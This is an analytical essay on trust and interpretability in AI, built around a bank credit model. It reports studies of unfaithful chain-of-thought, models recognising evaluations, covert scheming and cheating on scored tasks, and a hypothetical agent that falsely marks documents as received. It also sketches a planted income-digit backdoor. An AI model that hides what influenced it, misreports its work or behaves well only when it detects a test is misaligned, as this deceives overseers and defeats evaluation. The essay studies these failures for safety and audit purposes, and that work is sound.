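Large language models can't be replaced by models simple enough to show in a page of graphs, but many write out their reasoning. Lipton's worry that an explanation might only appease people also applies to this text. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning.

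Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered each of 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged that influence. Excluding a hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

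The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. Young reclassified the same cases by searching for telltale phrases and giving unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent and ranked the hints differently.

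| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question mark it as correct | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Somebody obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

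The gap for the professor probably arises because the two methods count different things. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor's belief, while Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning *depended* on it. The models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. If a branch manager had written "I'd refuse this one" in an applicant's file, a loan officer would want to know both whether the model's reasoning mentioned the remark and whether its decision depended on it.

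Some of the unacknowledged switches may be accidental, because a model can change its answer when the wording of a question changes. Reordering the options produced 186 switches to the target answer, and the hint about an earlier conversation produced 650. If 186 of those 650 were also accidental, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge, the acknowledgment rate for that hint would be about 50 percent instead of 35.5 percent.

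The wording of the hints also affects how often a model discloses them. Young's six types of hint come from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who by his account found a disclosure rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 percent for the same model and thinks his more explicit hints are part of the reason. A rate from one such test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would disclose a subtler influence in a real loan file.

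In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied subtler influences. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's own views. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the views. It appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool the model had supposedly called. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

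All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the views, and also when the information came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This matters for a bank whose model looks up records itself, because most of what influences such a model arrives through tools.

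Coincidental matches might explain part of the difference. Each question appeared with both of two opposing views, so an answer that ignored the user and took a side would match the user's view about half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model did not take a side when the information was absent, which should remove many coincidences but perhaps not all. If models ignored tool results more often, more of the matches with tool results would be coincidences, with no decision to record.

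*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it. The written argument would then be a true but incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. This is a fair objection to calling every trace that omits the hint false, but an officer who wants to know whether the manager's remark affected the answer needs the complete account.

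The disclosure rate determines how much she should be reassured when the reasoning doesn't mention an improper remark. Suppose such a remark sways 20 of every 100 answers, and the reasoning discloses it in 70 percent of those cases. If a trace shows no sign of the remark, she should lower her estimate that it swayed this answer from 20 percent to 7 percent. With a disclosure rate of 35.5 percent, she should lower it only to 14 percent. Written reasoning is therefore better at giving her grounds for suspicion than at removing them, and it helps less as disclosure becomes rarer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

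The officer may not see the reasoning at all. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He interprets this as suppression, though a brief answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually see no sign of the hint.

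### Recognising good reasoning

A faithful explanation is useful only to somebody who can follow it. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be too big to understand as a whole even though each prediction uses only one short path through it. A loan officer could follow the path for one applicant and still not know how the tree treats everybody else. That path may be enough for her to decide about this applicant, but the bank needs to understand the whole tree to trust the model.

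The explanation also has to cover what the person cares about. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* warns that an explanation can be accurate and easy to follow but irrelevant to the person's expectations. A very coarse explanation can be enough. Somebody who thinks the number of commas in a text should never affect a decision only needs to learn that the model ignores commas. Intrinsic trust therefore doesn't always require a full account of a model. An applicant who fears that the bank penalises her district could be satisfied by proof that neither her district nor any proxy for it affects the score.

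Sound expectations are harder to form than the asthma case suggests. Doctors had established that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients long before anyone trained a model. Lenders have no equally settled theory of why people default, so a loan officer's idea of good reasoning about credit may come partly from experience and partly from prejudice. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* counts an expectation as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract. That rules out prejudice in principle, but the officer can't always tell which of her expectations qualify.

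A model can also reason well in a way that nobody expects. In the pneumonia data, patients whose doctors had not measured their blood urea nitrogen had a lower risk. This pattern makes sense because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, though it would be odd for a doctor to argue that a patient is safe because nobody has tested him. The pattern would disappear if the hospital began to test everyone, so reasoning that relies on it may not stay sound.

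Suppose that the bank's network finds that people who pay small bills on the same day each month nearly always repay their loans, whatever their debt ratio. The officer has never heard of this pattern, but unlike the claim that asthma is protective, it conflicts with nothing she knows, so she has reason to investigate it rather than reject it. Lipton describes researchers who use models this way, as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment. Until someone tests the pattern, she has no intrinsic grounds for trusting the model on this point, but if she refuses to use the model, she may be giving up better predictions.

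The more a model's abilities exceed those of the people who check it, the more often this will happen. Mathematical proofs are a partial exception, because people can check them step by step, but a credit score has no such steps.

### From good reasoning to good results

The last premise connects the model's reasoning to what it will do. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue against a related inference, in which scientists train a model that reliably predicts a phenomenon, obtain a faithful explanation of the model, and conclude that the phenomenon works the same way. They say this does not follow, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, so neither shows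 whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

They develop the argument through three cases. In one real case, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labeling the left and right sides of each image. Because the positive and negative images came from different sources, these markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis. That correlation did not hold at new hospitals, where the networks lost about half their performance.

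Now suppose the false clue never fails, because sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A model that relies on posture and a model that detects disease will then make identical predictions on all the available data, so more testing of that kind can't tell them apart. Researchers would need a case in which a sick patient lies like a healthy one. The available data contain no such case, so they would have to obtain one, for example by altering an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike.

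In the last case, which involves no false clue, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one works the same way the phenomenon does. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has the matching model will believe something true about the world, but only by luck, because with the other model she would have had the same evidence for a false belief.

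Oh and Jin write about scientific knowledge, and they accept that a model can predict without sharing the structure of the world. Their argument therefore does not show that a bank is wrong to trust an accurate model. The case of the two perfect models also counts against requiring intrinsic trust. A model that is right about every applicant meets a contract of accuracy even if its workings resemble nothing in economics, and distrusting it for that reason would be a mistake.

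The case of the patients' posture, by contrast, supports inspection. Testing cannot distinguish the two models, but a faithful explanation would show that one of them relies on posture, and a radiologist would know that posture is not disease. Oh and Jin stress that this knowledge comes from the radiologist, since the explanation presents posture and disease in the same way. In the argument for intrinsic trust, this knowledge belongs to the premise about sound expectations. An explanation therefore adds most to trust where people already know a lot about the subject.

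Even then, the explanation may leave out something the person needs to know. Oh and Jin consider developers who build a model that must reason through the right parts in the right order. This prevents the model from using posture, but it doesn't determine how the model carries out each step. Likewise, the bank's officer could see that a model uses debt and late payments, as she thinks it should, without seeing that it mishandles people with unusually high debts. The premise is more plausible when the aim is to rule out a particular kind of failure, such as a decision based on posture or postcode, than when the aim is to show that a model will be right in general.

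### Looking inside the network

A language model's written reasoning is part of its output, so it may leave out some of what the network computed. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those computations. According to Williams and colleagues, researchers in this field look for mechanisms, meaning parts of a network that work together to produce its behaviour. They often test a suspected mechanism by changing or switching off a part and observing the effect. If the bank's network had an internal signal for the applicant's district, a researcher could alter only that signal and see whether the score changed. The result would be direct evidence about what the model uses, whatever reasons it gives in writing.

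A recent example comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every position in the text. The lens estimates how small changes in h affect the list at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word:

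J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. This separates what the model is generally disposed to produce from what it produces in one context. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's own last step ranks words by how strongly h disposes the model to produce them, now or later.

The top words often name things that appear in neither the input nor the output. For example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had noticed a bug in some code it was reading. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, which suggests that the model recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden harmful tendencies sometimes emerged. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will pass it, so inspection might reveal a fault that good test results would hide.

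The removal experiment does not show that the model "knew" in every sense a person might mean. Williams and colleagues discuss earlier studies that claimed to find a model's "beliefs" in its internal numbers. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that information inside a network counts as a belief only if the network uses it to guide what it does. The removal experiment partly answers this kind of objection, because the model's behaviour changed.

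The lens covers only part of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Even in the layers where it works, it doesn't describe most of the features the model represents. When the part it does describe was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, so much of the computation happens outside that part. An auditor who found nothing suspicious with the lens therefore could not rule out a problem. The lens would also be no use for the bank's original neural network, which has no vocabulary.

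Better tools might cover more, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. One popular method finds more or fewer features depending on the settings researchers choose, and they have no principled way to pick between the results. Williams and colleagues suggest using whichever division best serves the purpose. Two auditors could then give different but accurate accounts of the same credit model, one suited to finding discrimination and the other to predicting errors. Williams and colleagues add that researchers need to study a model's behaviour to work out what to explain and which mechanisms are plausible, so even trust based on its internals depends partly on observing what it does.

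Few people can check findings of this kind. Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without its help, but they can try the method on other models. Gurnee and colleagues point to results for open models on a public website, and Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example. Success on open models would be some evidence that the lens works on Claude, but it would not confirm what the researchers saw in Claude.

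Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several experts whom the company invited to comment. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and that Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response. Their questions may well have improved it. However, a commentator who discusses results with the developer is less independent than an auditor who can run the model herself. For now, a bank that trusted Claude because of these findings would be relying on others' judgment, mainly the developer's.

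## Trust based on how a model has behaved

A bank that can't see inside a model, or can't understand what it sees, can still measure how often the model is right. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls trust extrinsic when it rests on a model's observed behaviour. The paper compares this to trusting a doctor without knowing how she reasons, because she has a long history of correct diagnoses or because she graduated from an institute known for examining its students rigorously.

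### Trusting the test

A medical degree is good evidence of competence only if incompetent students fail the exams. For the same reason, the paper describes extrinsic trust as "trust in the evaluation scheme". It counts a scheme as trustworthy if only models able to keep their contract can pass. Suppose the loan officer trusts an accurate model because it did well on 1,000 old files, but the developer had also trained it on those files. Her trust is unwarranted, even though the model is good, because a model that had merely memorised the files would have done just as well.

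Apart from asking an expert, a person can get evidence of a model's behaviour from its record in use or from a test set. For a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications, the record covers real applicants, but the bank doesn't choose who applies, so it may wait years to learn how the model treats a rare kind of application. It may also have to rely on early signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months, instead of whether the loan is eventually repaid. With a test set, the bank picks the cases. To check for equal treatment, it can collect 2,000 applications from each of two groups, even if one group makes up a small share of its customers. But the model's accuracy across those 4,000 applications would not reflect its accuracy on the bank's usual mix of applicants.

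The paper also states the assumptions behind any such evidence. The data must be correct and represent the cases in question, the process that produces them must not change much over time, and the measure must reflect what the contract requires. A result of 85 percent would mislead the bank if its records listed some repaid loans as defaults, if a recession changed who could repay, or if the bank had mainly wanted equal treatment.

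### Shen's argument

Shen goes further and argues that evidence about behaviour is enough to justify trust. He treats an AI system as a function, a program that turns input data into output data. The function is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Some programs use random numbers, but a starting value called a seed fixes the whole sequence, and Shen counts the seed as part of the input. Anyone with the program can therefore repeat a model's decision under identical conditions to check its consistency, which is impossible with a human loan officer. Since a function has no motives, Shen drops questions about its good will and asks only what it can do and how consistently.

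His next premise is that trusting a model means expecting certain behaviour under a contract. A contract, in his definition, has three parts: the cases the model will face, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule that says whether the result is a success. The bank might name next year's applicants as the cases and the share of correct predictions as the task, and count 80 percent or more as success. How far the bank should trust the model is then a probability, which in slightly simplified notation is:

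P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

Here f is the model, T is the set of tasks and D is the range of cases, some more common than others. S equals 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The bar means "given", and B is all the evidence the person has about the model's behaviour. Shen calls each item in B a behaviour certificate, a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about how the model will behave. The probability is subjective, so two people with different evidence can reasonably assign different values.

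Suppose the bank tests the model on 400 of this year's loans and it gets 344 right, or 86 percent. Chance would seldom shift that result by more than about 3.5 points, so if next year's applicants resemble this year's, the model will almost certainly reach 80 percent. The bank thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they will. If they don't, it thinks the model has a 40 percent chance of reaching 80 percent. The overall probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94 percent. Testing another 4,000 of this year's loans would hardly change that figure. To raise it, the bank needs evidence about next year's applicants, or about how the model performs on unfamiliar ones. Shen describes early medical models whose developers tested them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would do well at another.

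Shen concludes that interpretability is not necessary for trust, because a person who can run the model at will, on any data and any task, can gather the evidence that the formula calls for without seeing inside the model. He also argues that interpretability is not sufficient. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". New drugs likewise have to be tested in trials, however good the theory behind them.

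### What running a model leaves out

The bank can run its model on a million invented applicants and see what score each would get, but to test the model's accuracy it also needs to know who repaid, and it has that information only for people it lent to. Similarly, the hospitals in the pneumonia case could not have found out what happens to asthma patients who go home, however many times they ran their models. Shen's claim holds for contracts that concern only outputs, such as giving the same score to two files that differ only in the applicant's address. For other contracts, it holds only if someone also has the right data.

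Even for outputs, an auditor who can run any case may not know which ones to run. Suppose a dishonest developer has altered the model to approve anyone whose stated income ends in the digits 7413. If the last four digits are roughly random, one file in 10,000 triggers this rule. An auditor who runs 10,000 random files has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and if she does trigger it, she will see one odd approval among the model's ordinary mistakes. She could read the rule in a small decision tree, but she might not find it by inspecting a large neural network. Shen admits that free querying, though enough in principle, can take enormous effort in practice.

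Shen's title claims that running the model is also *necessary*, which is harder to defend. A bank that uses logistic regression can see that the weight on late payments is negative, so it knows without running the model that another late payment lowers any applicant's score if nothing else in the file changes. Shen allows for such cases. He writes that internal knowledge can be enough when models and contracts are simple, and he restricts his claim to "many real problems". The officer is another exception. She may have ten years of scores and repayments without ever having been able to run the model on a file of her choosing. She does need evidence of how a complicated model behaves, but querying it freely is only one way to get that evidence.

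The argument is weaker for contracts that nobody can write down completely. Shen concedes that ethical requirements can be hard to put in a form a computer can measure, but he wants people to work on this rather than fall back on interpretability. Until they succeed, he grants that interpretability has an advantage, because a person who sees how a model works may judge it unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. Suppose the bank's model uses several hundred facts about applicants' spending, and an auditor finds that pharmacy purchases lower the score. The bank had no rule about illness because it hadn't thought of one, so no test of its written contracts would have caught this.

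Shen warns against settling the contract after seeing the model, which reverses the responsible order. His concern is with developers who build a model first and then look for a use for it. The bank in this example is instead adding a requirement that the model doesn't meet. It should still write the new rule down and test for it, but it learned what to write by inspecting the model.

### Inputs that nobody controls

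Determinism is useful for a model that reads four numbers, but less so for an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and takes in new information along the way. Suppose the bank has a language model process an application from start to finish. The model reads the applicant's emails, searches company registers and asks for missing documents, and each reply becomes part of its next input. Given the same emails, search results and random seed, it would do the same thing again, but the bank will never see that combination twice.

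Shen accepts that a model becomes effectively unpredictable to people who don't control its input. Determinism is still useful after something has gone wrong. If the bank has saved the whole input, it can repeat the run with one email removed and see whether the agent still makes the bad decision. Before deployment, though, the bank needs to forecast inputs that other people will write, some of whom will be trying to influence the agent. Once applicants learn that a certain phrase in a covering letter improves their chances, many more letters will contain it, and the previous year's record will be little help in predicting how the agent handles them.

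This weakens the contrast Shen draws between models and people. Determinism guarantees the same output for the same input, but most extrinsic trust concerns new inputs. Shen points out that a bettor can trust a chess player based on past games, yet the player is not deterministic in any sense the bettor could use. For both models and people, the inference from past behavior is sound if the new situation resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

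### What a clean record is worth

Ordinary mistakes are easy to measure. If a model is wrong about 15 applicants in 100, a few hundred files will show it. Rare and serious failures are much more expensive to rule out. Suppose the bank wants to let the model approve small loans overnight, and fears that it will occasionally lend to an applicant whose file shows no income at all. It runs n representative cases and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

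(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a bank tests a model 300 times without a failure, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If even one trial fails, the bank needs considerably more trials to support the same claim.

| Failure rate to exclude with 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
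|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

At 100 loans a night, 30,000 trials would take 300 nights. A bank that retrains its model every month would record only about 3,000 loans for each version. It could instead run each new version on 30,000 stored files, as long as the failure is visible in the output. The bound also applies only to the whole mixture of applicants. If one in ten has a short credit history, 30,000 clean trials include about 3,000 of them, which excludes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for that group but not 1 in 2,000. For agents, small risks also accumulate over a long task. A clean run of 3,000 separate steps still allows a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000 per step, which would mean an almost 10 percent chance of at least one failure in a task of 100 steps.

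Shen names this expense as one of the main reasons to want interpretability. A person who understands a model can think of realistic cases where it would go wrong, without collecting any data first. He says interpretability is especially good at revealing limitations. For example, an analysis of an image classifier found that it used spoons to recognise pictures labelled "chocolate sauce". From this, a person can predict errors on pictures of spoons without sauce and on pictures of sauce without spoons. Random testing might need thousands of pictures to reveal the same pattern.

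Shen thinks evidence that a model reasons *well* is weaker. Even dozens of reassuring discoveries about what it has learned would not certify that it will succeed, because the fault may be somewhere nobody looked. He also thinks explanations create a second problem of trust, since the officer must now ask whether both the score and the explanation are right. He cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the models' mistakes. Shen therefore recommends interpretability as one source of evidence about behaviour, but claims that a person can manage without it. The rule of three gives some idea of how much testing that would take.

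### The case for reliable black boxes

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defended relying on computer simulations in science even when nobody can follow the computations. They called their position computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood optics. In the same way, a scientist is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation, even if the calculation has too many steps for her to check.

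She still needs some way to tell that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek pointed to tests of the software against known solutions and measurements, checks on whether results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Pozzi, who present computational reliabilism as a rival to transparency, list similar indicators for AI: a system's technical robustness, its compatibility with computer-based scientific practice, and the social process by which scientists come to accept a belief. These indicators cover more than past results, since an expert who confirms that a simulation uses the right equations is looking at how it works, though not at each step of the calculation. The position therefore supports trusting opaque models that people have embedded in careful scientific practice, but would give much less support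 to trusting a model on its accuracy figure alone.

It is also hard to say which process has to be reliable, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. In an earlier example, the bank's model was right for 85 percent of all applicants but only 58 percent of those with short credit histories. When it scores a recent immigrant with a short credit history, the officer is using a process that can be accurately described as right 85 percent of the time or as right 58 percent of the time. The narrower description is plainly better for the officer's decision, but it could be narrowed again by age or occupation until too few past cases were left to show whether the process is reliable. To choose sensibly between the descriptions, she needs some idea of which facts affect the model's accuracy, and an explanation might give her that.

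In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London defended black boxes in medicine against critics who said doctors should not act on recommendations they can't explain. London replied that doctors routinely do. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful because the theories behind them were wrong. London argued that where knowledge of causes is so patchy, producing and verifying good results can matter more than explaining them, and that putting explanation ahead of accuracy could hurt patients.

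The comparison with drugs is a strong argument against the view that trust always requires understanding, but it also sets a high standard for evidence. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients and not to others, then compare the results. An equivalent trial for a model would compare hospitals or bank branches that follow its recommendations with others that don't. Most reported accuracy figures come from old records, which is closer to predicting from patients' files who got better than to testing a pill. A drug also stays the same from year to year, whereas a bank may retrain its model monthly and applicants adapt to it, so the results of one good trial would not stay relevant for as long.

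Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientific conclusions from observation always carry some risk of error, even when humans do all the work, so insisting on full transparency before believing an AI system's output may be unusually demanding. This is a fair objection to requiring full transparency, but we can still ask how large the risk is and whether partial understanding would reduce it.

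### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In 2025, three philosophers debated whether opaque systems deserve trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is not required for any trust in AI that matters. He accepts that some notions of trust plausibly require explainability, but argues that those notions are the wrong ones to apply to AI and that the ones that suit AI do not require it.

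Baron explained the idea in an interview for *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone. If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you may expect her to act out of good will, and then you need some understanding of why she acts as she does. Baron thinks current AI systems have no good will for an explanation to reveal. He says a good record is enough for trust in Nguyen's sense, which is an unquestioning attitude. People sometimes stop questioning a device simply because they could not get on with using it otherwise.

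Baron even says that nobody needs to be *able* to explain the system. Suppose you find an alien object in a field, and it turns out to be very good at suggesting recipes you like. After using it for a while, you could reasonably rely on it, even if no human could ever discover how it worked. He does think relying on it would be easier if you had an explanation or knew that somebody could give one.

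Ning Fan objected in a short reply, *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that the opacity of these systems makes them inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson sides with Baron and argues that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows. He describes Baron's view as a claim about what people may trust "given a sound inductive basis", so it matters when a model's record provides one.

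The recipe machine can show when a good record is enough. Suppose it has produced 1,000 good recipes and no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to 3 recipes in 1,000 might still be bad, so someone using it three times a day could get about three bad meals a year. That record is more than good enough if a bad meal is a dull one, but nowhere near good enough if a bad meal contains a poisonous mushroom. In that case, it would help a great deal to learn that the machine picks its ingredients from a list of edible ones. Opacity alone doesn't disqualify the machine, so Fan's conclusion, as Robertson reports it, seems too strong. But Baron's example appeals partly because mistakes do little harm and the user notices them at dinner. A loan takes years to go bad, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid.

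Baron also separates trust from other reasons to want explanations. In the interview, he imagined a person who receives a large debt notice from Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, and is told only that an AI system calculated the debt. That answer would not help the person challenge the debt, however accurate the system was. He allowed that it might be morally better for society to give up some efficiency and insist on systems that people understand. His argument is therefore compatible with requiring explanations by law, provided the justification is not that trust is impossible without them.

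### When the record misleads

A model's record depends on the conditions that produced it, which often include human supervision. Suppose a bank's model recommends 1,000 loans. A loan officer rejects 60 of them, and 47 of the remaining 940 borrowers default, which is 5 percent. Based on this record, the bank lets the model approve loans on its own. But the 5 percent rate resulted from the model's and the officer's decisions together. If half of the 60 applicants she rejected would have defaulted, the default rate for all the loans the model recommended would have been 7.7 percent.

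Tests can also reward the wrong thing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same behaviour, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

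Suppose a bank tests an agent that collects missing documents for 100 loan files, and a file passes if every document is marked as received. The agent obtains the documents for 45 files, marks them as received without obtaining them for another 25, and fails on the other 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if the bank accepts the marks, 45 percent if cheating counts as failure, and 60 percent if the bank discards the files where it cheated. Discarding those files assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, but it may have cheated because their documents were hard to get.

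A bank that wants the documents should use the 45 percent figure. The bank has also learned that the agent misreported its work on a quarter of the files, which breaks a contract of honest reporting regardless of the agent's success rate. Extrinsic trust assumes that the measure captures the contract. This measure did not, and a larger test with the same scoring would have given a more precise answer that was still wrong.

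Test results are also harder to trust when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained models to consult written rules against deception before acting, then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. The researchers could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

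Suppose a bank's agent recognises 90 percent of test files as tests and behaves perfectly on them, but misleads the officer on 5 percent of the rest. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.5 percent. In real use, which it never mistakes for a test, the rate will be 5 percent, ten times higher. If it recognised every test, it could complete 30,000 trials without a failure, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 would apply only to its behaviour when it believes it is being tested.

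Such an agent is still a deterministic function, and Shen could correctly say that the test used the wrong inputs. But then his claim that running the model is enough holds only if testers can produce inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones. This is easy for the bank's original network, because four numbers from an old loan file look just like four from a new one. For an agent that writes to applicants and moves money, testers usually have to invent the surroundings, and an inbox with three messages or a customer with a perfectly round income may let the agent detect the test. The bank can reduce the problem by replaying stored cases and watching the agent closely in real use, although a failure at that stage can hurt somebody.

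Evaluators can also check a clean record by inspecting the model's internals. If they could remove its internal signs of recognising a test, as Anthropic's researchers did in their work with the Jacobian lens, they could run each test with and without those signs and compare the results. A large difference would be a reason to discount the clean record. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might recognise a test in some way that the evaluators didn't remove.
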